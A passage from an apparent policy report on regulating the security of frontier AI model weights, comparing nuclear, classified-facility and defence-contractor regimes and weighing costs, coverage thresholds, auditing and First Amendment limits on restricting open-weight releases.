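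**Authorisation for federal use** would need only new White House guidance and purchasing rules. It would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. A government office would decide how sensitive the model's intended use was, and the developer would hire an accredited assessor to test its security. Approval might last two years, and the office could suspend or revoke it.

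This option works only if federal business is worth more to a developer than the required security costs. A company that earned $300 million a year from agencies would lose money by spending $400 million a year to keep their business. Approval delays could also weaken this option. FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with applications, and some agencies have used cloud services that it had not approved.

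Under **industry certification**, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit the auditors and publish a register of certified models. A neutral panel would settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. Developers know their own systems, so their rules might be more practical than a government's, but they would also have reason to keep those rules easy to meet. A 2019 review found that the standards the electricity industry had written for itself did not fully cover recognised good practice in cybersecurity.

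**Self-regulation with government help** has no inspections or penalties. The government would share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, and give developers access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. This help would be useful under the other options too, especially if the law required SL5.

The mandatory option gets the highest security rating, although Mitch and colleagues aim its requirements at about SL3 and SL4. The top tier of the federal-use option, for models that handle secret and top-secret data, requires the equivalent of SL5. The mandatory option scores higher partly because it covers every high-risk developer, whether or not it sells to the government. RAND calls for complete isolation only at SL5, so a legislator who wanted an air gap would have to go beyond the mandatory option as it stands.

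### The nuclear regulator's cybersecurity rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalised its cybersecurity rule for power plants in March 2009, building on orders it had issued after the attacks of September 2001. The rule requires plants to protect the digital systems involved in safety, security and emergency response. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), the guide to the rule, explains that a plant must provide "high assurance" of protection against attacks up to the "design-basis threat", an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand. The rule therefore specifies the result a plant must achieve and the attackers it must protect against, and a good rule on weights might do the same.

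Each plant writes a cybersecurity plan, which the NRC must approve. The NRC's guide recommends arranging a plant's networks in five levels, with the most critical systems on the innermost level, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, a summary of the rule. Those systems can send readings out through one-way devices, but nothing on the office network or the internet can send commands in. A later draft of the guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, presents its advice as one approach that NRC staff consider acceptable, so a plant can propose another.

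Resident inspectors watch a nuclear plant's daily security operations, and specialists from regional offices examine a sample of activities such as access control and training. The NRC also oversees mock attacks on each plant. An AI regulator could use resident inspectors too. Six METR staff now have wide access to Anthropic's internal tools, which is a voluntary step in that direction.

The NRC moves slowly. In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked it to narrow the range of equipment that the cybersecurity rule covers. The NRC refused seven years later, in August 2021 (NRC, *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*, 2021). A specific duty to notify the NRC of cyberattacks took effect only in December 2015, more than six years after the main rule, and plants had until May 2016 to comply (NRC 2015). At that pace, an AI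 regulator would be answering questions about models that developers had already retired.

The NRC is now loosening its oversight. In April 2026 it voted to run its security inspections with about half the resources, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Inspectors will focus on a plant's overall performance and spend less time on individual requirements. The announcement covers physical security and does not mention cybersecurity inspections. The NRC bases the change on 25 years of experience, which a new AI regulator would not have.

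In June the NRC proposed a wider revision of its security rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and guards, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Among other changes, the cybersecurity rule would require "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance". The NRC decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same in practice, so the new wording may change little. The proposal was probably not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

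### Classified facilities

In the United States, a government official must accredit a room before a contractor can use it for classified work. The contractor also needs a facility clearance, which it gets through the National Industrial Security Program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the program and requires contractors to report in detail on their security procedures. A company that falls short can lose its clearance and with it all its classified work, and an employee who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison.

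The programme's rules are unusually detailed. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detail made them easier to understand and follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid for the variety of real workplaces, and a security expert warned that companies may meet the requirements on paper and assume they are safe.

Even a strict programme needs enough inspectors. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the agency then in charge could not review about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in the 2016 financial year. A company that doesn't expect an inspection has less reason to keep up its standards.

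An AI law could refer to the programme's manual instead of repeating its rules. The NRC proposes to do this for nuclear companies that handle classified information, by deleting its own duplicate rules. The drafters would then need to write only the rules specific to model weights, such as the output limit. But the manual's main purpose is to keep secrets from people without clearance, and it does not cover a secret that is a program which must continuously answer questions.

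### The Pentagon's contractors

Many defence contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. The Pentagon at first accepted their word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not apply the required controls consistently. Some lacked multifactor authentication (a basic defence against stolen passwords), and some handled known software flaws poorly.

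These findings helped to bring about the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose final rule came out in October 2024. It has three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic requirements | The company, every year |
| 2 | 110 requirements from a NIST standard | An outside assessor every three years for many contracts; the company itself for others |
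| 3 | 24 further requirements against advanced attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

A senior company official must also confirm each year that the company still complies. Knowingly signing a false statement could expose the company to legal action, even in a year without an assessment.

The Pentagon took five years to go from the audit to the final rule, and planned to phase the requirements into contracts over several more years. If Congress ordered a similar scheme for AI today and it took as long, the first certificates would arrive in the 2030s, after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

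CMMC's pass mark would also be risky for model weights. A contractor that scores at least 80 per cent can get a conditional certificate and has 180 days to fix the rest, although certain requirements must be met before the certificate is issued. This is reasonable for a small manufacturer protecting a few drawings, but an AI developer could score well over 80 per cent with no working output limit. A weight-security scheme could use the same system if the requirements to be met first included the output limit, the inventory of copies and the control of outside connections.

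Many small companies, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that the contractor rules keep them out of defence work. This is less of a worry for frontier developers, which can afford security staff, but it could affect the smaller firms that supply or host them.

### How far the comparison holds

The one-way device that protects a reactor lets readings out and blocks incoming commands, because the operators fear a malicious one. AI developers mainly need to stop the weights from getting out. Reversing the device would let code and questions in and keep the weights from leaving, but it would also block the model's answers. The nuclear rules therefore offer no ready-made solution to the hardest problem in weight security, which is to let useful answers out while keeping the weights in.

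A nuclear plant may also run the same control system for decades, so a regulator has time to study it. If an AI developer changed 20 programs a day and a regulator took 30 days to approve each change, 600 changes would be waiting at any time, some of them urgent security repairs.

A regulator could avoid this by approving the system's physical parts and its software differently. The walls, cables and output limit of a weight enclave should change about as rarely as a reactor's controls, so government inspectors could approve them in advance and again after any alteration. For software, inspectors could approve the developer's method of testing and signing programs, then check that the developer follows it. The signed-code rule in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues would make this easier.

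Nuclear regulators have a physical measure of failure. Under the NRC's proposal, a plant's defences would have to prevent any release of radiation above a fixed dose. Nobody has an equivalent measure of the harm a stolen model would do, and there are few past cases from which to estimate it. An AI regulator would instead have to judge something that comes before the harm, such as whether a skilled team could get the weights out.

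The regimes also differ in how much power the government starts with. A nuclear plant cannot run without a licence, which the NRC can revoke, and the government decides who may hold its classified information. An AI developer owns its weights and needs no licence to train a model in the United States. Of RAND's four options, only the first would give a regulator comparable power over a developer that doesn't want government work.

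AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, because there are few frontier developers to inspect. Sixty investigators with the right skills would be plenty for ten developers, though sixty were far too few for a million health organisations. Mitch and colleagues doubt that the government has enough technical expertise. It would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists whom the developers also want to hire, and an inspector who hopes to work for a developer later may be reluctant to criticise it.

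The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value and attract both states and sophisticated insiders. That is a good reason to write specific rules for them, but experience from other regulatory regimes is still useful on questions that have little to do with technology, such as how many inspectors to hire and whether to trust a company's own report.

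### When a company approves its own rooms

In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits protected rooms, which a government official would normally do, and the company's own clearance system replaces the government's. The same security department could therefore decide both whether a room is safe and who may work in it.

A practical reason for self-approval is that the government normally accredits rooms only for its own secrets, so a developer that wants to protect its weights has nobody to apply to. Self-approval is also faster, and a long queue for government accreditation would make the task force's six-month switch to SL5 impossible.

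Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt that self-approval is worth as much as government accreditation, and self-assessment has a poor record elsewhere. The health regulator and the Pentagon both trusted organisations to assess themselves, and both found widespread failures when they checked. Many of those organisations were small and had little security expertise, unlike frontier developers. A developer's security chief is more likely to know what is wrong and be under pressure to overlook it. Suppose the chief finds a gap in a room's shielding a week before a major training run. Refusing to approve the room could leave chips worth billions of dollars idle, and the chief's own boss would probably have to accept the delay. A government official would not answer to that boss, but would also have less reason to hurry.

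A law could combine government inspection with self-certification. A government inspector could approve the design before construction, when changes are cheap. The company could then certify the finished room itself and start work. The inspector would have to visit within, say, six months and could withdraw the approval. The company would not have to wait for an inspection before starting, but its security chief would know that one was coming.

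### Who chooses the auditor?

Private auditors could do some of this work, and both Illinois and the White House Accord will rely on them. Under Illinois's independence rules, the developer still hires the auditor, who may want the job again next year. If there were ten developers, an auditor who lost one as a client for being too strict would lose a tenth of the possible customers. A regulator could remove the pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into.

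An auditor who advises a company and then inspects it is partly checking their own work. The Pentagon's scheme bars assessors from certifying a company they recently helped prepare. Their employers must also meet ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026). Yet Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in many regimes do a lot of good by explaining the rules and helping organisations correct mistakes. A regulator could keep both independent inspection and helpful advice by assigning them to separate teams.

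An independent auditor can still miss serious weaknesses if its methods are poor. Businesses that take card payments have to pass automated security scans. When researchers tested the scanning tools, some did not consistently detect known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses had received certificates as a result. Mitch and colleagues attribute this to technical limitations and do not suggest that the scanning companies were biased.

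A regulator can test its auditors by hiding a known fault and seeing whether they find it. The NRC's drug-testing rules already use this method, called blind performance testing, in which laboratories receive samples whose contents the sender already knows, mixed in with real ones. To test auditors of weight security, a regulator and a developer could agree to leave a dummy file on an unlisted server, or to add a harmless connection that does not appear on the network diagram. An auditor who missed these planted faults would be unlikely to find real ones.

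Private auditors also lack secret intelligence about how foreign states attack. NSA and CISA testers have more of it, and they already test defence contractors free of charge. If they tested AI developers too, as Mitch and colleagues propose, a developer could not replace them with more lenient testers.

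## What would a requirement cost, and which models should it cover?

Developers would bear most of the cost of a mandate, with inspectors and testers accounting for only a small part. Nobody seems to have published a price for a complete SL5 facility. RAND warned in 2024 that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level, which lets legislators rank the levels but not budget for them. American regulators have to assess the cost of compulsory security rules before imposing them, so a mandate might produce the first official estimate. Mitch and colleagues point out that the Department of Homeland Security made such an assessment for chemical plants.

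### Buildings, chips and research time

An SL5 site needs shielded rooms, guards, alarmed conduit and chips that nobody sells yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If isolation made one-fifth of that computing 10 per cent more expensive, the extra cost would be about $200 million a quarter. Both percentages are invented, but even a small percentage increase on spending of that size would be a large sum.

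Some of the work takes years, however much a company spends. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add secure buildings, chips and trained staff at short notice. RAND advises a company that must climb several security levels within a few years to start the slowest items immediately, alongside the basic measures.

Research would slow down most where people work directly with the weights. A researcher who finds a mistake in a program today can usually fix it and rerun the program within minutes. In a weight enclave, the corrected version would first have to be tested and signed. If that took four hours, a bug that needed five attempts would take two and a half working days to fix. An air gap also cuts researchers off from online tools, including other companies' AI coding assistants, unless the supplier agrees to install a copy inside. Frontier developers can still run their own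 models there.

Anthropic has published no figure for the productivity lost in its prototype isolated environments. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of how useful, necessary and expensive these measures would be varied widely. A legislator who consulted only two or three experts could therefore get a very misleading idea of the cost.

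### Fewer people and slower repairs

RAND's experts were also split over whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. That limit would be hard to reconcile with the SL5 draft's rule that two people with the highest clearance must always be present in a protected room. Keeping two people on duty day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff before holidays and illness. Three sites would need at least 25. Under that limit, few places would be left for the researchers and engineers who improve the model. The restricted interfaces that RAND recommends would help, because researchers who use them don't need full access.

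Fixing software flaws would take longer too, because each update would have to pass through the staging area, testing and signing before it reached the enclave. A known flaw might therefore stay open longer than on a connected system, though the air gap would make it harder to exploit in the meantime. At SL5, RAND also forbids any back-up method of recovering encryption keys. This denies thieves an easy way to get the keys, but a company that lost its only key to a model would lose the model.

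Responding to a suspected break-in is expensive even without an air gap. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that shutting machines down to contain an attack wastes valuable computing time, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data AI systems move. Anthropic is spending over $100 million a day on computing, so a false alarm that stopped a tenth of its machines for a day would waste more than $10 million. The only published figure for the running cost of a related safeguard is for OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed.

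### Training at several sites

Developers sometimes spread a training run over several data centres because no single site has enough chips or electricity. The sites work on different data and regularly exchange their corrections to the weights. For a large model, these corrections can take up as much space as the weights themselves, so an enclave's output limit would block them.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that sites could exchange corrections once a day on encrypted drives during reinforcement learning. Ordinary training exchanges them far more often, so developers would have to find methods that work with long gaps between exchanges. If they found none, a company with five equal data centres could use only one of them for its largest protected model, and would need to train for five times as long or build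 a much bigger site.

### Smaller firms

A secure site costs much the same whether its owner is large or small. An annual cost of $100 million, for example, would equal 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half for one that earns $200 million. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict standards could keep small companies out of the market.

The US government gives small defence contractors free advice and training where it cannot relax the rules for them. Similar help would not cover the cost of a shielded building, so small AI developers might need to rent space in a shared one. This would lower each developer's costs, but keeping several companies' weights in one place would make the site a more attractive target.

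### Is real isolation feasible?

Some security practitioners expect developers to refuse isolation. In their experience, clients who hear what a high level of protection requires often reject it, install something much weaker and then treat the two as equivalent. They also doubt that isolation would be enough, and believe no set of measures could give a file in regular use even an 80 per cent chance of withstanding two years of a leading state's best efforts to steal it.

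Others reply that military programmers already spend years working on air-gapped networks. They admit the work is inconvenient, but think a company that starts early can solve the problems one at a time, for example by opening a second secure office near its employees' homes. A company that waited for an emergency would probably just ban working from home.

The military example is good evidence that engineers can work this way, but weaker evidence that a company could do so and keep up with its rivals, since a military unit doesn't have to release a better product every few months. Heavy spending on security also does not always prevent severe breaches. RAND's examples of organisations where it failed include several American intelligence agencies.

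The sceptics may well be right about the most determined states, and no public test could settle whether they are. Their prediction that developers would refuse isolation is an argument against relying on voluntary promises. If companies tend to install a weak substitute and call it equivalent, only a law with real inspections is likely to get them to do more. It is unclear whether legislators would pass one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

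The SL5 Task Force thinks isolation is achievable if construction starts early. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years, or sooner if possible. By March 2026 the group's target was 2028 or 2029, so the date may have slipped a little. In May 2026 Anthropic said it was sceptical about isolated networks within one to two years, but that period ends in mid-2028, so its doubts do not contradict the group's target.

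Much of this is beyond any one company's control. The Institute for Security and Technology says that reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive would take "unprecedented coordination" among AI companies, cloud providers, data centre operators and governments. Some of that coordination has begun. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centre security. A law may soon be able to cite finished standards for more than one security level.

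### One developer under different rules

Isolation is expensive, so the cost of a requirement depends heavily on which models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a wider debate about whether to regulate AI models or how people use them. Supporters of regulating models say this puts the burden on developers and leaves users free. A rule on weight security has to apply to models, because a thief will not obey rules about use. But it could cover only some models, based on the computing used to train them, their abilities, or what the developer does with them.

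A hypothetical developer has three models. Its chat model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, has millions of customers and showed no dangerous abilities in tests. Its hacking model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, can break into well-defended networks and is available to a few security firms. Its research model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and does most of the company's AI research. The company has never tested this model for dangerous abilities because it does not plan to release it.

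| Rule | Chat model | Hacking model | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous ability in tests | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if the law requires tests of internal models |
| Internal use for automated AI research | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Duty to be ready to isolate | Company must prepare a site | Isolated if it meets the trigger | Isolated if it meets the trigger |

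A threshold based on **training compute** gives the worst result here. The company would have to isolate its harmless chat model, and so stop selling it online, but could keep the two dangerous models on connected systems. Lowering the threshold to the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act would cover all three models, but the chat model would still have to go offline.

Mitch and colleagues' option for government-enforced standards reduces this problem by dividing models into tiers. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to plan for attacks by states and undergo government penetration tests. Developers of models between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have to meet basic standards and have a yearly audit. Below 10²³, developers would register the model and certify their own compliance. The hacking and research models would fall into the middle tier, which would give both some protection but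 not enough.

With a compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether the rule will apply, and can prepare a site in time. A regulator can also check the developer's figure against the company's records of chips and hours. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance every eight months. If that continued, the computing needed would fall to an eighth in two years. A developer could then match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations with only 1.25 × 10²⁵, and escape the rule.

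**Tested capability** is closer to what the public is worried about, and it would let the company keep selling its chat model. But nobody can test a model until its weights exist, and by then the weights may have spent months on a poorly protected system. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. In the SL5 draft, each company sets its own capability thresholds for the models it protects. That is reasonable for a voluntary standard, but in a law it would let each company decide whether it was covered.

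RAND suggested in 2024 that companies could apply protective measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. A law could do this by combining the two tests. Every model above a fairly low compute threshold would need strong protection during training, and the developer could relax it once independent tests found no dangerous abilities. The chat model would spend a few months in isolation before going on sale. The hacking model would stay isolated, as would the research model until somebody tested it.

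**Internal use** would cover the research model even if it failed every test of hacking or weapons knowledge. It suits a law meant to preserve a national lead or to stop a model from copying itself, but it misses the hacking model. A regulator would also have to measure how much research the AI was doing. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report on the automation of their AI research every quarter and after any important change. Those confidential reports could give early warning that a model would soon need isolation. They would work less well as the only trigger, because a company could count research tasks in a way that kept it below the threshold.

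ARI also limits its blueprint to a handful of well-resourced developers, where it thinks the main risks are concentrated. That would spare small firms the cost of compliance. But if a company of forty people had made the hacking model, losing its weights would be just as dangerous, and the blueprint would probably not apply.

Developers need to be able to read the rule, whichever test it uses, because they can't plan a building that takes years to construct around a threshold they haven't seen. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that the government had not published the framework behind what he calls the Trump administration's "de facto" licensing system for AI models, so it was unclear which models the system covered.

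### A duty to be ready

A law could impose the duty in two stages, so that companies make the slow preparations before they have to disrupt research. In the first stage, crossing a compute threshold would require the company to prepare a site, order suitable chips and vet its staff. In the second, a dangerous test result or heavy use of the model in AI research would require the company to move the model into isolation by a deadline. That deadline could be six months, the SL5 Task Force's goal for making the switch.

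The hypothetical company would start preparing because of its chat model, but could keep selling it. The hacking model would trigger the second stage as soon as the test results came in, and the research model would trigger it once it was doing enough of the research. The company would avoid most of the productivity loss until there was a clear reason for it, and could use the new building for ordinary work in the meantime.

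The company might never need the preparation it pays for. Suppose preparation costs $500 million, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a model will need isolation before the company could otherwise have built a site. The money is well spent if, when isolation is needed, being ready would prevent more than about $1.7 billion of expected harm. That threshold is low for a model that could help an attacker cause a catastrophe, but high for one that is only a commercial success.

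Open-weight models are also so close behind that a model might lose much of its lead in six months, while its developer was still moving it into isolation. The second stage would therefore have to start early, for instance when a model came close to a dangerous ability. The developer would also have to train its next model inside the isolated network from the start. An inspector could check that the developer was ready by asking it to move one model into the site and work on it there for a week.

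### Developers who publish their weights

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once anyone can download it, so a duty to protect weights should end when the developer publishes them. Protection before publication is still useful, because test results may lead the developer to keep the weights private, and a theft during testing would remove that option.

A law could therefore treat open developers like everyone else until release. If the hypothetical company planned to publish its chat model, it would keep the weights isolated during training and testing, then post them online. The isolation would inconvenience the company for a few months.

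The hacking model is the harder case. If the law required the company to keep the model's weights in isolation for as long as they were dangerous, the company could never publish them. The storage rule would then be a ban on publication, which in the United States raises the question of whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers model weights.

The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, to get the State Department's permission to share an encryption program. The department refused permission for both the source code and his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that both were protected speech. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that weights differ from the code in Bernstein's case because people can read source code and learn from it, whereas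 weights are instructions for a machine.

Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and make it as narrow as possible. The digital rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls, thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

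In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They nevertheless consider a restriction on releasing open models a prior restraint, a rule that stops expression before it happens. American courts are especially reluctant to allow such rules, but Mark and Scher conclude that the government could probably still require developers to get approval.

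In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. Similar rules for weights would slow a regulator somewhat, but they would make the law more likely to survive a legal challenge. They would also address EFF's complaint about export controls imposed without clear and fair standards.

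Even so, a ban on publication would be legally risky. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A duty to guard unpublished weights looks much safer legally, because it concerns physical and network security and leaves the developer free to publish.

Political considerations also favour exempting published weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule exempted them, and *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed within days of its release, while Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did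 not, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). A security bill that also restricted publication would probably face opposition from most of the industry, including companies that might accept stricter rules for the weights they keep private.
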